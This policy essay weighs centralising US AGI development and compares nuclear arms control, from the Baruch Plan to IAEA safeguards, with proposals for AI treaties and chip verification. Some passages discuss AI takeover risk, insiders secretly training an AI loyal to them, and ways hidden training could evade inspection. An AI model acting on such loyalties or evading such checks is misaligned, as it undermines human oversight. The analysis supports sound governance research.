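In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2028 and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure location. No such project exists yet, but the essay remains the best-known case for one.

A merger would end the race between American companies, and with it much of the pressure to skimp on safety tests, though teams inside the project might still compete.

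The government could also protect the model weights better. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined foreign states from stealing weights. The threat is real. Hashim and Irwin (October 2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the FBI had arrested an alleged spy whom OpenAI had discovered.

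Pooling chips and researchers could also lengthen the American lead, giving the project more time to work on safety. Suppose the leading American company is four months ahead of China, and a merger makes its work 1.5 times as fast. After two years it would be 16 months ahead. But if China merged its own projects and sped up by the same factor, the lead would shrink to less than three months, because China would need less time to do the same work. If China carried on as before and bureaucracy made the American project a tenth slower, the lead after two years would be about a month and a half.

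The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had a different aim when it called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, argued that countries that first exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the work priority for supplies. That plan would leave several companies racing each other, with more public money, so it would bring few of the safety benefits of merging the projects.

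Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to merge projects, but describes what a government project would need to use its lead well. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which US intelligence set up in 1959 and which cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

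The project would also have to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if it couldn't do so safely. That would be difficult for an organisation set up to win a race. The Manhattan Project had no such arrangements, and it carried on after Germany surrendered.

### The case against

The most careful case against a merger is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note, last updated in March 2025, compares how one project and several would affect racing, security and power.

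Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Governments could regulate several companies instead, and competition sometimes rewards safety. Forethought considered such regulation "pretty feasible", but the United States has so far done little of it. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety pact (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Görgen criticises the pact in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), pointing out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish anyone.

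Some AI company leaders and employees support going further. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want independent testing and a US-led oversight body, though they disagree about the US government's role. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask it to merge the companies. If those tools worked, they would provide one of the main benefits of a merger without creating a monopoly.

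Forethought is unsure whether a merger would make the race with China better or worse. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan. A president who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would be harder to steal from, but thieves would have more reason to try. Forethought thinks better protection would be less likely to stop China than weaker thieves, because China has the most skill and would have an even stronger motive. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings than the separate companies put together, which would give thieves more ways in. The government could also protect several companies if it wanted to.

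Forethought's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies each have a reason to sell their best models widely, and each employs experts who could expose another's wrongdoing. A monopoly could keep its best AI for itself, and someone inside it could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, with fewer outsiders able to notice. This could help a small group carry out a coup and perhaps rule permanently.

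A government monopoly would also work closely with the president. One person might then hold both powers that worry Gibbons, to launch nuclear weapons and to release dangerous AI. The Manhattan Project is a poor model for preventing this, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed and Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Anthropic could object in public and in court when the Pentagon refused to limit its use of Claude, but a government laboratory probably couldn't do either.

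Checks and balances might help, but Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Competitors are harder for such a project to ignore because they don't need its permission to exist.

A merger also creates a single point of failure. If the project overlooked a flaw in its training method, no other American team would have a comparable model to find it in. But a second team would help only with mistakes that people can still correct, and they might not be able to correct a takeover by misaligned AI.

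Forethought considers the overall effect of a merger "very unclear", and its best guess is "probably net bad". It is right to be cautious, since the guess depends on several judgements that could easily be wrong. One is that misalignment has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which Forethought recognises is lower than many people's estimates. Somebody who put the chance at 50% would have a much stronger reason to accept a dangerous concentration of power, provided that a merger did make misalignment less likely.

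### Between one project and many

Public ownership would not necessarily merge rival projects, because a government that owned half of every AI company could still let them race, and would earn money from the winner. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would transfer half of the largest companies' stock to a public fund. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that nationalising AI would accelerate a fusion of corporate and government power, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to nationalise the companies because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, put more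 emphasis on the public interest.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a public, civilian project modelled on the Apollo Moon programme. It would fund safety research, unusual approaches to AI, electricity supply and help for small businesses. They think a secret military project would destroy public trust and provoke China. If their project took the same share of the economy as Apollo did, it would cost about $100 billion a year.

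That is much less than the roughly $740 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, so the private race would continue alongside it. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, so China may find the name less reassuring than Chessen and Martell hope. Their plan is a good way to spread the benefits of AI and fund neglected research, but it does little to stop companies from neglecting safety.

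In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals such as China. A country might own up to 20%. The US government would promise not to seize the company, which could put some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a share of the profits would feel less need to race or commit sabotage, but accepts that they wouldn't abandon their own projects today.

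Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. Bostrom puts worldwide share ownership at about 0.91. If Americans owned an AGI project equally and the other 95.8% of people owned nothing, the figure would be 0.96. The difference is small, and the comparison equates shares with votes, even though a poor American's vote counts as much as a billionaire's while shareholders with more voting shares have more votes.

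Protecting the company from seizure could also make it harder for the government to control. Bostrom would let the US government halt development until the company met safety standards. But investors who could lose a lot of money might fight a long pause as hard as they would fight confiscation.

A joint project could instead be modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Several governments would fund it and share control, as CERN's member states do, so no single president could easily misuse it. Bostrom objects that such a project would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies because its staff would come from all over the world. He is promoting a rival design, but his point about spies is a good one, because fundamental physics doesn't need the secrecy that an advanced AI project would.

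Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network, is a more commercial model. Member countries invested in it, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated at first, then gradually lost influence to the other members. Washington might be easier to persuade to join an AI project on similar terms. But the Soviet Union and its allies still built a rival system, Intersputnik. A joint AI project of either kind would also have rivals unless governments agreed by treaty to close them.

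| Design | Racing | Theft | Misuse of power | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies, as now | Strong at home and abroad | Several targets, mostly weak security | Companies limit one another | Rivals may spot a flaw; any one of them may cause a disaster |
| One US government project | Ends at home; may worsen with China | Best guarded, but most tempting | Greatest danger | Easier to pause; few outsiders to spot a flaw |
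| Apollo-style programme | Companies still race | More security research, but more openness | Spreads AI's benefits widely | More varied methods and safety research |
| Open investment, one company | Ends at home; slightly weaker abroad | Depends on government help | Company and state restrain each other; the rich gain influence | Can pause, if investors don't prevent it |
| Open investment, several companies | Much as now | Much as now | Power more dispersed | Much as now |
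| CERN-style project | Continues without a treaty | Hardest to guard | States share control | Experts from many countries; slow decisions |
| Intelsat-style project | Continues without a treaty | Depends on the host and members | Biggest investors dominate | Members can object; profits discourage delay |

Forethought suggests a mixed approach in which a central project does only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then gives several companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. This would keep some competition but remove it from the most dangerous step. The central project would still have the best model, though, so somebody would have to make sure it kept sharing.

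### Facts and values

People who agree about all the risks could still disagree about a merger. Suppose it would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 8% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. Somebody who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the merger, because the total risk rises from 12% to 13%, but somebody who thinks a takeover is more than one and a half times as bad should support it. No experiment can settle how bad one outcome is relative to the other, because that is a question of values. Whether influence over AGI should go to American voters, to investors or equally to everyone in the world is also a question of values.

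Much of the rest of the dispute is about facts. The most important is how hard it is to align a superintelligence, which nobody knows. Nobody can be sure how China would respond to an American merger until it happened, and by then it might be difficult to reverse. Security is easier to investigate. Before deciding on a merger, the US government could help several AI companies protect their weights, then hire its best hackers to try to steal them, to find out whether a merger is needed to keep the weights secure.

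## International control, from the Baruch Plan to AI

Merging the American AI companies would not end the race between countries. Only an agreement between governments could do that, and scientists were already asking for one on nuclear weapons before the first bomb exploded. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating. Bohr left their meeting encouraged, but Roosevelt came away thinking mainly that Bohr might be a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which looks for lessons for AI in the history of nuclear negotiations.

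### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a detailed plan, with Oppenheimer as its main author. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Anyone else who built such a plant would be in violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. It would also do its own advanced research because, as Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a new threat.

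President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch made it much harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months, though only the United States had any, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

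Baruch's fight over the veto was mostly pointless because, as US Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace pointed out at the time, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the UN's permission. The order in which each side had to act mattered more. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

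Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, so they saw little reason to give it up. Inspections also posed a problem that no wording could fix, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet programme.

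A 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to terms that locked in America's lead. That explains the Soviet objections well, but Stalin would probably have rejected a fair plan too. This is hard to settle because historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

### How nuclear safeguards work

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered a more modest bargain, Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957, which inspects nuclear material but does not own it. By then, Summerscales notes, geologists had found that uranium ore was much more common than people had believed, so an international monopoly on mining was no longer practical.

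The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968, though France and China didn't join until 1992. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, but required them to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both wanted to stop anyone else from joining them.

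Each member declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. At a plant that handles plutonium, for example, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − removals − closing stock

The IAEA compares the result with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It also sets a time within which it aims to detect a diversion, based on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon.

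| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These are working figures rather than strict minimums. The Trinity bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

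Accounting alone can't reliably detect theft from a large plant. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%. Their typical error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 95% chance of noticing a theft only when at least about 264 kg is missing. So the IAEA also uses cameras, seals on containers and more frequent checks.

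Accounting also does not reveal a plant that nobody has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at sites next to ones they had visited. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement under which countries disclose more and let inspectors into more places. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for microscopic particles of enriched uranium.

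The IAEA can't impose sanctions itself. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members still have a veto. In 1992 its inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had failed to stop the program in the fourteen years between the inspectors' finding and the test.

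### Chips and bomb material

People who want an IAEA for AI usually want it to track chips. In a 2024 study that Hatz discusses, Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical and few companies can make them.

| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common; enriched uranium and separated plutonium are scarce | Ordinary chips are common; the best AI chips are scarce |
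| Supply chain | Many mines, few enrichment and reprocessing plants | One Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines; most leading chips come from Taiwan |
| Detectability | Radioactive; leaves traces | No radiation; large sites use a lot of power |
| Amount needed | Kilograms | Tens of thousands of chips for a large training run; far fewer to run the finished model |
| Change in the amount | Small; physics sets a floor | Falls quickly as software improves |
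| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years |

The supply chain is the strongest part of the argument. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, notes that China can't make advanced chips cheaply in large numbers without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Nuclear inspectors have never had such a narrow bottleneck to watch. The short life of chips also helps, because a country that lost its supply would gradually fall behind, whereas stolen plutonium stays dangerous for millennia.

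The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is weakest on the amount needed. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 90 days on about 32,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. But if efficiency kept improving about sixfold a year, about 150 chips could do an equivalent job in the same time three years later, and they would fit in an ordinary office building.

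In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks nuclear-style governance may suit dangerous AI if it takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and if inspectors can monitor its physical parts. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, he suggests the governance of genetic engineering as a model instead. Chip controls may therefore work for a limited time, which depends on how fast software improves.

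### What inspectors could check

Mauricio Baker made the best-known case for AI inspections in his 2023 paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He concluded from the nuclear record that, if governments prepared, they could reduce the difficulties to a level that arms control had managed before. They would need affordable ways to check what chips were doing without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system that they could quickly expand if they later decided to limit AI.

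AI inspectors, like the IAEA's, would have to check that declarations were accurate and complete. They could start by counting chips, comparing serial numbers with factory records and measuring a data centre's electricity use. They could check a declared training run by asking the company to save the model's weights at regular intervals, then repeating the calculations for some intervals chosen at random. If the company had falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

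Inspectors would also need to make sure that the company had declared every run, which resembles the problem of accounting for plutonium. If they couldn't explain 1% of a year's computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the gap would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Records of computing could be much more exact than a chemical plant's, but only if nobody tampered with the software or devices that kept them.

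Inspections of data centres would miss some things. A researcher can carry an idea for a better algorithm across a border, and a spy can carry a stolen model on a drive. Inspectors may also struggle to tell training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the good ones, which from outside can look much like answering customers. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that dangerous AI work is hard to distinguish from harmless work.

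Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked in the past under these two conditions. This is plausible for a secret government laboratory but much less so for today's companies, which can switch the same chips between serving customers and doing research.

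Later research has added detail to Baker's case, but his conditions still apply. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe workable methods for verifying several kinds of agreement, and think that research now could make future agreements cheaper and less likely to expose secrets. But they conclude that governments are unlikely to accept detailed checks on mobile AI devices such as weapons. Focusing on large training runs also looks less safe if, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026, most of the company's models that year took fairly little compute to train.

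### Proposals to limit or pool development

The strictest detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so anyone cheating would need either a much larger hidden site or much better software. Because better software would make cheating easier, the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

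MIRI models its proposed AI treaty on the NPT and its inspections, but with a much lower tolerance for failure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, then lists four countries that got the bomb anyway. The world has survived those four, but if one superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty with the NPT's record would not be good enough. The proposed treaty's research ban would also be harder to enforce than anything in the NPT, which lets physicists study whatever they like as long as they don't use it to make weapons. Scher and colleagues admit that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty.

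AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slower race instead of a ban. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of human geniuses while researchers worked on alignment. Each country would regulate its own companies and check that the other did the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system that traces 98.5% of chips to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. Getting the technology ready would take a year or two. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre.

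Plan A is closest to the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side counted the other's missiles. It also revives an idea from the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, each side would keep its newest computers within the other's reach, so a country that broke the deal would lose the advantage it sought.

Inspectors could leave more chips untraced under Plan A than under MIRI's proposal. If the world had 20 million H100s, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000, more than nine times as many as the 10^26 run needed. MIRI would consider that disastrous. Under Plan A, it would be tolerable as long as the legal projects stayed well ahead of any hidden one. This assumes that a project that is behind can't do much harm, which may be true if it is seeking world domination but isn't true if it is engineering a virus.

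Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections can show whether a country is keeping an agreement but can't give it a reason to keep complying as technology and leaders change. He adds that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, a point also acknowledged in Plan A's own assessment. His first objection applies to every arms control treaty, and some lasted for decades anyway. But those treaties limited weapons that neither side wanted to use, while under Plan A both countries would have to hold back a technology that could make them richer every year.

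MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes postponing most of the bargaining until a panel of experts announces that AI has crossed an agreed threshold for an intelligence explosion. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and host an international convention. The agenda would range from control of automated armies to ownership of resources in space. One advantage is that governments could commit to a meeting without agreeing now on what it should decide.

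The nearest nuclear parallel, the UN atomic commission, is discouraging. It met only after the bomb existed, and by 1946 the United States had a monopoly to protect and the Soviet Union wouldn't stop its own programme. MacAskill's convention would meet before anyone had superintelligence, if the experts recognised the threshold in time. But a month is very short for talks on all these subjects, and the country with the best AI would be hosting them.

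Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project with a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moments. The project would resemble the Atomic Development Authority, except that companies are already doing the work it would take over. An earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", is modelled on Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits widely and keep chips from countries that refused to join.

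### What exists in late 2026

None of these plans is in force. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the kind of preparation Baker recommended, but it doesn't propose any limits.

Dario Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and to let the government block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

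Sacks has a point about paperwork, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one, but the waiting period would mainly slow the leading companies. If Chinese developers are three to six months behind and don't wait, two or three waits of 75 days could erase the American lead. Amodei's plan would therefore be much easier to sustain if China adopted something similar.

International agreements on AI are weak so far. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the agreement commits signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. By contrast, the two countries that mattered most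 in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union, both took part in that year's failed talks on nuclear control.

On 23 November António Guterres called for governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The NPT came seven years after the UN resolution calling for it. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A framework might still be useful without American support, for instance by setting common rules for reporting incidents, but it couldn't limit the companies furthest ahead.

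### Who would gain from a freeze

In a Hoover paper of June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson proposes that Washington and Beijing negotiate directly and use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Claude Mythos, as the nuclear powers used the NPT to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Companies would also agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Ferguson points out that the Soviet Union wouldn't discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up, but he argues that China should want to talk now because it is behind and has reason to fear an American attack.

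The 1940s are a counterexample, because the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable then, and Stalin responded by building a bomb as fast as possible. There may also be little time left to stop the spread. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so on that estimate others would match it by October 2027 at the latest.

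Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that any American proposal was a way of keeping China second. Ferguson reports that in May 2026 Anthropic urged the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening its restrictions on chips. The NPT gives Chinese officials another reason for suspicion, because it requires the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament and all five still have nuclear weapons.

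Whether international control would favour the leader depends on its design. If governments license a few companies and keep chips from everyone else, the leaders stay ahead. If everyone has to stop at the same ceiling, the followers can catch up, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. This makes their proposal fairer to China than the Baruch Plan was to the Soviet Union, but it also makes support in Washington harder to win. The United States would still have more chips if the agreement broke down, so China would probably want limits on those too.

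A fair bargain should in one way be easier to reach now than in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union might have reached one if their military power had been more equal. Baruch could offer only a promise to give up American bombs eventually, in return for immediate inspections. The United States and China both have advanced models and large data centres, so each could open some of its sites to the other on the same day.
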